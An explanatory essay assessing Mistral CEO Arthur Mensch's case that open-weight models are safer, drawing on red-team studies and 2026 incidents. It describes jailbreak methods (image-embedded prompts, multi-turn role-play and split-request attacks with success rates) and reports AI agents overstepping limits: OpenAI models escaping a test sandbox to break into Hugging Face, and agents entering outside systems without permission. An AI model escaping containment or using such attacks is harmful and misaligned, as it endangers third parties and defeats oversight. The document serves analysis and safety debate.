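# Arthur Mensch's case that open-weight AI models are safer and more trustworthy

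## What Mensch argues

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. He studied at École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, worked at Google DeepMind, and left at 30 to start Mistral in April 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, both then at Meta. By August 2026 the company was worth roughly $23 billion and had more than 100 large business customers (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). Its American rival Anthropic was worth more than forty times as much, and Mistral's models trailed the best American models and some Chinese ones. Since 2023 Mensch has argued that AI models are safer and more trustworthy when anyone can download them. He has made this argument in interviews, posts and company announcements, and it divides into five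 claims.

### Open and closed models

Training a model produces a file of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Whoever holds the file can run the model and change it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud partner, and users send it prompts and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs (Fortune, 2025).

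Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source in the full sense. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wants developers to release the code and the training data too, or at least an account of the data that others can audit. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he called downloadable weights alone "open distribution". Mensch generally uses "open source" for models that are only open-weight by this stricter standard, and Mistral does not release its training data.

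Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behavior. Guardrails are the refusals that developers train into a model and the filters they put around it to block harmful uses. Shieldstral, a small open-weight safety classifier that Mistral AI released in August 2026, can serve as such a filter. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. A red team can do much of this through black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In a white-box test, the tester looks inside the model or alters it, which requires the weights or equivalent access.

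### 1. Outsiders can audit and red-team an open model

On 27 September 2023, the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, Mistral AI argued in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) that open models would let public institutions and private firms "audit generative systems for flaws" and detect misuse. Early in 2024, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in a public conversation, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that open source was the right way to make the technology "secure and well evaluated". He told TIME much the same in May 2024, citing the security record of open-source software as a precedent. On X, Mensch (2026) shared a 24 July post in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited open models with strengthening safety and cybersecurity.

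Anyone with an ordinary account can already red-team a closed model through its API, so Mensch's claim has to rest on what access to the weights adds. The weights make white-box tests possible. They also let a laboratory repeat an experiment on the same file a year later, whereas the supplier of a closed model can replace it at any time.

The part about detecting misuse is less convincing. A closed supplier can see the prompts sent to its model and notice misuse, but no supplier sees the prompts when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Mistral was also writing about something narrower, the detection of misinformation, for which it called open models "our strongest bet". Open weights can help with this, since a detector that has a model's weights can compute how likely that model was to write a passage. But this works only for models whose weights the detector has, and fine-tuning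 produces versions it doesn't have.

Mistral also does not disclose its training data, which limits what auditors can check. Without that data, Landay argues, researchers cannot study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different populations. Liesenfeld (2025), writing about Mistral Large 3 for the European Open Source AI Index, went further, arguing that true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. That seems too strong, because testers can measure what a model does without knowing what data it was trained on, although they cannot rule out that the data included the test questions. Mensch told TIME that he would love to be more transparent about data but had to weigh this against protecting trade secrets, since intellectual property was all that a small company had.

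### 2. Users can specialize an open model

The September 2023 text predicted a future of "many different specialised models", each adapted to its task and compressed as far as possible. On the Big Technology Podcast in January 2026, Mensch compared models with people, saying that no human can solve every task and that "you of course need some amount of specialisation". Global Advisors reproduced the passage.

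Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a model to read loan agreements. It collects a few thousand agreements and its analysts' answers about them. It runs the model on the agreements, compares each output with the analyst's answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After enough rounds, the bank has a new file, a model that sorts and phrases things the bank's way. In a conversation with Gil, Mensch described fine-tuning as "demonstrating the task" and distinguished it from putting documents into the prompt, which supplies knowledge. He also told Gil that a model with seven billion weights can become very strong at one task but cannot hold all the knowledge of the world. A company that needs only that one task can therefore run a small model cheaply.

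He expects application makers, his term for companies that build a product on a model and offer it to users, to do this work. In *Creating a European AI unicorn*, an interview McKinsey published in May 2024, he said that they would need to differentiate themselves and "to own the technology deeply", which requires access to the entire stack. If they all rent the same general model, their products will differ little. Application makers also have the documents and expert judgments required for fine-tuning.

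Mensch has some support on usefulness. The hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on evaluations by Bridgewater's investors. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, the tuned model reached 84.7 percent accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2 percent for the best general model. It made about 30 percent fewer errors and cost roughly a fourteenth as much to run. The two companies ran the comparison themselves and have products to sell. The Decoder added that large general models have repeatedly beaten specialized ones in fields their training data covered.

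Mensch also thinks a specialized model is safer, because it is easier to test. He told Gil that the safety problem worth attention was how to build products "that you can control well and that you can evaluate well". The bank can define a correct reading of a loan agreement and test for it, but nobody can do the same for every request that a general chatbot might receive.

But fine-tuning a model for one task leaves many of its other abilities in place, and it can damage the guardrails even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They took two models trained to refuse harmful requests, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless instruction-following data. Both models then complied with harmful requests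 more often than before, though the damage was smaller than after fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with current models, but it does show that a well-meaning application maker cannot assume the original guardrails survive.

OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service, so specialization does not strictly require open weights, but the supplier of a closed model decides which changes to allow. In its 2023 text, Mistral cited developers' ability to "customise the guardrails" as an advantage of open weights, but this also lets developers remove them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe that weights can be used for almost any application, "from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack". On this evidence, specialization makes a model more useful, but it makes the finished product safer only if the application maker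 tests again after fine-tuning and repairs what the training has weakened.

### 3. Users must take a closed model on trust

In a June 2026 post, Mensch wrote that users of a closed system cannot "own, inspect, audit, or improve" it. Mistral had already complained in its 2023 text of dependence on "the choices and biases of black-box model providers". Users of a closed model can rely only on the developer's account of how it came to behave as it does, and may not learn when the developer changes it.

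On LinkedIn in July 2026, Mensch extended his distrust of closed models to the companies that supply them. He wrote that as customers connect these models to their internal systems, suppliers who insist on retaining data learn how those businesses work, and that some labs "have a track record of going after their most successful customers". Stan (2026) noted in *Mistral CEO* that Mensch offered no evidence that suppliers use customer information to decide which customers to go after.

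The claim holds for ordinary users of a closed model but is too sweeping as a claim about everyone. A closed developer can give outside evaluators the access that white-box tests require and let them publish what they find. The public then relies on the evaluators and the terms they accepted, which is better than relying on the developer alone. Most users of an open model will not inspect it themselves either. A hospital that downloads one is unlikely to have staff who can examine billions of numbers, so it will also depend on specialists, but it can choose them freely and they need nobody's permission. Landay has a stricter standard than Mensch. He thinks open weights are enough to establish whether a user can run a model, but that full open source is needed to establish whether the user can trust it.

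### 4. Open weights prevent lock-in

Lock-in is dependence on one supplier that is hard to leave. Trust here means confidence that the service will remain available on terms the customer can accept. At the RAISE Summit in Paris, in a panel published in July as *Who Controls AI?* (2026), Mensch compared AI with energy. He said a country needs security of supply, so it can import some of its AI but not too much, "otherwise it's dependency". He told WIRED the same summer that buyers want diverse sources "so that nobody can turn you off". In his LinkedIn post, he made the financial case to companies that if they don't control frontier AI, the growth it brings won't be theirs.

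A downloaded model works without its developer's consent. Users can move it from one host to another, keep an old version that suits them, and continue using it if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt. A model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence protects its users less than one with a permissive licence, such as Mistral 7B, which was released under Apache 2.0 and can be used commercially.

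This protection covers the model but not the hardware it runs on. Nolan describes Mistral itself as still dependent on American technology, with all its new computing capacity running on Nvidia hardware. Customers who cannot afford the hardware for a large model have to rent it. Customers also get newer versions only if the developer keeps publishing weights. Businesses can reduce their dependence on any single supplier without open weights by building their systems so that they can swap one model for another, a practice that Nolan reports is spreading. However, this does not help a customer who loses access to every closed model at once.

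### 5. Misuse is no reason to withhold weights

In November 2023 the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted the law to cover foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that France, Germany and Italy had unexpectedly rejected this. Mensch took their side in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, and he compared models to the C programming language, which nobody regulates even though it can be used to write malware.

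TIME asked him six months later whether he could imagine developing a model he would prefer not to release openly. "Not in the foreseeable future," he answered, because he considered the capabilities of Mistral's models predictable. He called a model "a neutral tool" and said of releasing weights, "I only see benefits."

Mensch argues that application makers are responsible for preventing harm. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he took this position in October 2023, after critics objected that Mistral 7B had no moderation, and added that model developers should supply the tools for guardrails. He applied the same view to military customers in May 2026, saying "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business" in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). That September, he called the American safety debate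 "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" and said that companies need systems to contain their AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO tells CNBC US AI safety debate covers rivals’ ‘negligence’* (2026). Containment works on both open and closed models, so it is not a reason to release weights, but it fits his view that safety belongs in the product around the model.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes the opposing case in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argues that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to every product built on it, that the makers of those products know less about the model than its developer does, and that rules that burden only the product makers give the developer no incentive to design adequate controls. Mensch, however, predicted a "second order pressure" in a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarized,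 in which regulators hold application makers to account and application makers then demand models that they can control and verify. This is plausible where the application maker has customers and a regulator to satisfy, but a person who downloads a model to commit fraud has neither.

The claim also depends on how much harm the models can do. In the 2024 conversation with Gil, Mensch said that fears about bioweapons lacked evidence. But he called imitated voices and deepfakes "very concerning" and said that Mistral had avoided them by keeping to text, which was "never an enabler of very harmful behavior". This is a large concession, because a developer who avoids a product because of how people would use it does not regard every model as a neutral tool. The case for releasing weights then has to be made separately for each model.

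### Mistral's own mix of open and closed releases

In February 2024, Mistral launched Mistral Large, then its flagship, as a closed model and offered it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fortune reported that critics said the company had abandoned its open-source ethos. "This is not something that we changed on," Mensch told TIME. He said Mistral had always meant to combine leading open models with premium features for paying customers.

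The record partly supports his account. The September 2023 announcement promised "optimised proprietary models" alongside the open ones. It also promised to distribute the proprietary models as "white-box solutions", with weights and code, and Mensch told Gil that Mistral shipped the weights of its commercial models to some customers, who could fine-tune them. Those customers could inspect the models they had bought, but the public could not. Mistral Large was as closed to people who used it through an API as a rival's proprietary model.

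Mistral opened the weights of its flagship models in two steps. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a research licence that did not cover commercial use. On 2 December 2025 it released the weights of Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In June 2026 Mensch promised open weights for the coming models as well.

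Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument. Mistral cannot match the top models on performance, as The Decoder pointed out, and it gains most where customers want independence from American suppliers. It gives weights away and earns money from hosting, customization and engineers who work inside client companies, so every firm he persuades not to use a closed model is a possible customer. That is a good reason to check his facts and notice where he supplies none, but not to dismiss the argument. Landay, who wants universities to build leading models, makes much the same case against lock-in, and the sellers of closed models have their own interest in rejecting it. Whether outsiders find faults in open models and whether those models keep running when a supplier withdraws are matters of record that do not depend on Mistral's business.

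## Do outsiders find the faults? Tests of Mistral's models, 2023 to 2026

### Mistral 7B

Outsiders found faults in Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, within days of its release in September 2023. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers, and reporters ran their own tests for 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. The model gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse, and it listed the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Sifted reported that it would also explain how to make a bomb, which Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. Its refusals were inconsistent. It declined to explain how to beat one's wife and suggested a therapist, but it answered a question about attacking a woman in the street with seven steps.

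At the Sifted Summit in early October, Mensch said of the missing moderation, "It was not a mistake." He argued that the best way to ensure safety is to build a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it in what it may answer. The model builder supplies tools for this second step, and the application maker carries it out.

Röttger mainly complained that Mistral had published no safety evaluation and had not told users that the model was unmoderated. That objection holds even if Mensch is right about who is responsible, because an application maker who doesn't know that guardrails are missing won't add them. Mistral posted a notice that the model had no moderation mechanism only after Röttger had publicized the answers. By then nobody could withdraw or alter the copies already in circulation, because Mistral had released the model as a torrent, which lets anyone with a copy pass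 it on.

The episode is an example of outside testing, but it provides little evidence about open weights. Röttger and the reporters ran a black-box test, typing questions and reading the answers. Anyone with an account could have put the same 178 questions to a closed chatbot.

### Two later tests

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI safety products, tested Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text, for its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025). The company wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It turned each prompt into an image paired with text, so that the harmful request could be in the image while the text looked innocent. Human reviewers helped judge the models' answers, which were all text.

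On average, 68 percent of the prompts produced harmful content. Enkrypt AI also calculated that the Pixtral models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material on child exploitation, and 18 to 40 times as likely to produce dangerous information about weapons. These ratios are less reliable than the 68 percent figure because the rival models rarely failed, so a few more or fewer harmful answers from them could change the ratios a lot. The report says 90 percent of the weapons prompts succeeded in drawing out harmful answers. If Pixtral Large failed that often, its rivals failed about 5 percent of the time on the lower ratio and about 2 percent on the higher one, which is a wide gap in either case.

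Enkrypt accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. Mistral had published the weights of Pixtral 12B, but the testers didn't need them, since their method also worked on the two closed models they used for comparison.

Six months later, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which also sells AI security. The only Mistral model was Mistral Large 2, by then 16 months old. The team first sent each model 1,024 single prompts. It then ran longer conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacks, adapting each message to the previous reply. These attacks had 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as role-play, or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and reassembling the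 answers.

| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu GLM 4.5 Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

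Mistral Large 2 did worst in both rounds. Chang and colleagues linked its results to its lack of moderation mechanisms, which Mistral itself acknowledged. The most effective attack on the model, splitting up the request, succeeded in 95 percent of conversations.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted the attacks and judged the conversations, and the team warns of false positives and negatives. The team reports 499 conversations "across all models", which is hard to reconcile with a design that gives 480 combinations of aim and strategy for a single model. Gemma's low score may also partly reflect its size, since a model with one billion weights can fail at a harmful task without refusing it. The team tested no closed models, so the results cannot show that open models are easier to break.

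Cisco's testers queried the models through APIs or on local machines, and they do not specify which they used for Mistral Large 2. Either way, they treated the models as black boxes and would have used any downloaded weights only to obtain answers.

Both tests therefore support Mensch's view that outsiders find faults, but not his view that they need open weights to do it. Both companies profit when customers worry about unprotected models, though Enkrypt's finding that most of its prompts worked would be alarming even if the true figure were half that.

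### What the weights add

A black-box tester sees only how a model responds to the prompts they try. A tester with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, and use the result to search for prompts that break the guardrails. They can also fine-tune the model to see how much training it takes to remove its refusals.

White-box testers can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Activations can show signs of a problem that isn't visible in the model's answers. For example, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of testing only the finished model.

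Soligo, Turner and colleagues needed such access for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying how a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They produced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and compared its activations during harmful and harmless answers. The difference gave them a "misalignment direction", a pattern of numbers associated with the harmful behavior. When they removed this pattern from the activations of other versions of the model, including versions fine-tuned on different bad data, those versions also gave fewer harmful answers.

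Nobody could have run this experiment through an ordinary API, which returns only text. The experiment also matters for Mensch's application makers, who routinely fine-tune models and could look for such a pattern in their own products. It did not use a Mistral model, but anyone can download Mistral 7B and try the same procedure. Outsiders would need the developer's permission to try it on a closed model.

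This is the best evidence for Mensch's first claim, that open weights let outsiders audit a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2025) agree that open weights allow more open research and testing. But they find little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models, and they argue that studying the risks rigorously requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

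Mistral has been less open about its training data and safety testing. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company no points on any of 20 indicators about training data. The report assessed Mistral Medium 3, which is closed, but Mistral keeps the training data for its open models secret too. The report also found no published risk evaluations for Mistral Medium 3 and no account of whether its safety training had worked.

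Having a model's weights doesn't let users check every child safety measure. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects progress reports from AI companies for Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. Mistral reported that it had checked all its datasets with its own classifiers, which remove images containing nudity before training, but it chose not to disclose how accurate those classifiers were. Nobody can recover that figure from the finished weights, so users of an open Mistral model have to take the company's word on this point, which is what Mensch objects to in closed models.

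### Open-source software as a precedent

Mensch argues more broadly that the safest technologies are open source, because many people can inspect them and repair what they find. In April 2014, for example, researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted a large share of web traffic. The code did not check the length stated in a certain type of request, so an attacker could make a server send private data from its memory. Once the developers knew this, they could find the faulty lines, add the missing check and publish the correction for anyone to read. However, public code did not guarantee early discovery, since the bug had been in released versions for about two years.

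A model has no faulty line like this, so no one can find the cause of a dangerous answer by reading through its weights. To fix the model, a developer has to train it further, then test whether it refuses more of the requests it should and still does everything else as well as before. Outsiders can repeat those tests on the new weights, but they cannot confirm by reading them that the fix is complete.

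Old copies are a problem in software too, since nobody can recall an outdated version of OpenSSL. But the owner of an outdated server is the one in danger, and so has every reason to install the fix. Someone who uses a model for fraud will want to keep the old version, because it complies with their requests. A published fix therefore protects honest application makers but doesn't stop a dishonest user who already has the old weights. The supplier of a closed model can replace it for everyone at once, and Mensch leaves this advantage out of his comparison.

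It also matters whether the developer fixes the faults at all. After the complaints about Mistral 7B, Mistral added its notice and later offered a separate moderation service, a small model that detects harmful text. This fits Mensch's division of duties but leaves the main model unchanged. When Mistral released Mistral Large 2, ten months after Mistral 7B, it still acknowledged that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

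Mistral's response to the Pixtral findings was vaguer. Davies (2025) reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that a Mistral spokesperson said the company had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, would examine the results in detail and was "partnering with Thorn" on red-teaming. Thorn told Davies that it was not then working with Mistral on red-teaming, although the two were in discussions.

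Mistral's progress report to Thorn covers the year to April 2025. Enkrypt published just after that period, so the report cannot show whether Mistral fixed Pixtral. Mistral described automated child-safety tests of its text and multimodal models and named further red-teaming as a priority for 2025. Portnoff and Simpson, who did not audit these statements, saw no gap between the testing Mistral reported and the testing it had promised. Weeks later, most of Enkrypt's prompts were getting through, so outside testing had exposed a weakness that Mistral's report had not. By October 2026, Mistral was releasing Mistral Large 4 after a round of red-teaming, a practice that had changed somewhat since 2023.

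### Evaluators inside closed laboratories

In late 2026 the largest closed developers responded to the charge that users must take their models on trust by giving selected outsiders access rather than publishing weights. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions.

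Six METR employees took up the work, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it,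 so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it themselves. Soligo and colleagues had no such restriction, and anyone can download Qwen and try to reproduce their result.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Their access has a defined scope, and they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment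 tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers.

These arrangements partly answer Mensch's argument. The developer chooses the evaluators and controls some of what they publish, whereas anyone may test an open model and publish the results without asking. But the evaluators can examine things that a published model doesn't contain. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it reacts to worrying behavior. Some of the most severe risks may also arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders can test the released weights.

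Mensch's criticism of his rivals concerns this kind of risk. On 29 September 2026, he told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for competitors' "negligence". He was talking about AI agents, which with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". There were recent examples. Constantin (2026) recounts in *'A cover for the negligence'* that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission that month. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into real organizations' systems.

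Such incidents support a charge of poor containment, but not the suggestion that the safety debate is only a cover for it. The day before the interview, OpenAI had canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. Mensch proposed containment as the remedy, not open weights, and added that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor their agents. Customers cannot learn from testing a downloaded Mistral model whether Mistral supervises its own agents better than its rivals do. To find that out, outsiders would need the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.

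## When access is cut or refused: the events of June and July 2026

On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependencies. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he described AI as a way of turning electricity into tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He said a country should therefore think about AI as it thinks about energy, and want a supply that is affordable, secure and sustainable. Once essential services run on AI, he said, their operators must be sure that nobody can cut off access, and this was not a theoretical question. He repeated the comparison with energy at the RAISE Summit and, according to *Who Controls AI?*, added that open-source AI lets countries own and adapt the technology instead of renting it.

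Buying from a domestic supplier and holding the weights are separate ways to secure a supply. A French company can run a closed model in France, and it can download an open one from China. In May Mensch argued mostly for domestic suppliers, saying that if Europe imported all its digital services from the United States, it would have no leverage over them. The comparison with energy is also limited, because a country that burns gas has to buy more, while a downloaded model never runs out, although it ages and still needs chips and electricity.

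### The Mythos warning

At the hearing, the inquiry's president, Philippe Latombe, asked about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Mensch answered that France could not consider letting Mythos scan its army's code, because the dependence could not be undone. He accused an American competitor of "marketing de la peur" (selling through fear) and said, without citing test results, that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability publicly credited to Mythos.

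His worry about the army's code is reasonable even without that claim. To scan code with a closed model, an army has to send it to someone else's servers, which then produce a list of the code's weaknesses. But refusing the best scanner is also risky, because if Mythos finds flaws that Mistral's models miss, those flaws stay in the code until somebody else finds them.

In May, few French organizations had access to Anthropic's Mythos. The French deputy Patricia Lemoine told the government in *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique* that Anthropic had opened it to about forty organizations, almost all American. The EU was negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*.

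### The June suspension

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strict safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

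Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could do it.

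On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

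Fable had been available for only three days when access was cut, so few customers can have built anything on it that they could not move to an older Anthropic model. The cutoff matters more as a precedent than for the damage it did. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a customer who spread its business across American suppliers would have gained little protection. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) concluded that access to the best American models now depended on the whim of whoever had the most influence in the White House that week.

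Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "it's impossible to cut off access" in this way once a model's weights are public (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). This is true of copies that users have already downloaded, but a government can still stop a developer from publishing the next version, and Stock warned that Chinese open models might face export controls. A closed model from a French company would probably have remained available after the June order too, so the suspension supports having suppliers in several countries as much as it supports open weights.

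### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models broke into its servers. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, and used the flaw to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, then broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws.

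After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the suppliers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left Hugging Face's systems.

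The disclosure did not name the suppliers. In a technical report on 27 July, Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Anthropic had explained such refusals on 30 June, before the attack. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable and what it answers. They block requests that could serve either an attacker or a defender, plus a margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an extreme example. The writer was transferred to a weaker model just for asking "What is protein?", which looks far less suspicious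 than a log of a real attack.

The June order may have made such refusals more likely. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported experts' fears that AI companies would remove abilities defenders rely on if they expected to be punished for models that can find vulnerabilities. Anthropic began using its stricter filter about a week before the attack, but it is unclear whether the filter stopped any of Hugging Face's requests.

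Open weights helped Hugging Face because a downloaded model comes without an outside filter like the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its servers for Fable. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. The team could also keep the evidence on its own machines, which no closed supplier's API would have allowed.

Closed suppliers can relax their refusals for customers they trust. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for vetted security teams, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to its partners for the same purpose. If Hugging Face had joined such a program earlier, it might have done its analysis without GLM-5.2, although it would have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside company. Vetted customers can also lose their access, as Anthropic's Mythos partners did in June.

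Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the same lesson Mensch would. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue's business depends on open models. His company was more cautious in its written account, where it said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

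### Data retention and changed terms

A supplier can also change the conditions of use while the service keeps running. In his July LinkedIn post, Mensch complained about forced data retention and the "immense leverage" that closed suppliers were gaining.

The part about retention is true of at least one important model. Anthropic said on 12 June that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, a "policy change" that it says has hurt it with customers. The company says it wants to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* adds a case in which the supplier had no choice. A US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs during a copyright suit by The New York Times. The court exempted enterprise customers and API customers with zero-retention agreements, and later lifted the general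 order.

Mensch offered no evidence that suppliers use customers' data to pick their targets. The Next Web points to a better documented problem, which is that suppliers can cut off competitors. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from its models while building a rival product, Claude Code. A supplier can do this without seeing any of the competitor's data. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir made complaints like Mensch's about AI labs that month, and Fortune (2026) observed that the argument also helped both men's businesses.

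When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, its prompts stay there, so no outside provider retains them. If it rents servers to run the model, it still has to accept the host's terms. Mistral says its own hosted services retain no data, but customers have to trust that claim, just as Anthropic's customers have to trust its 30-day limit.

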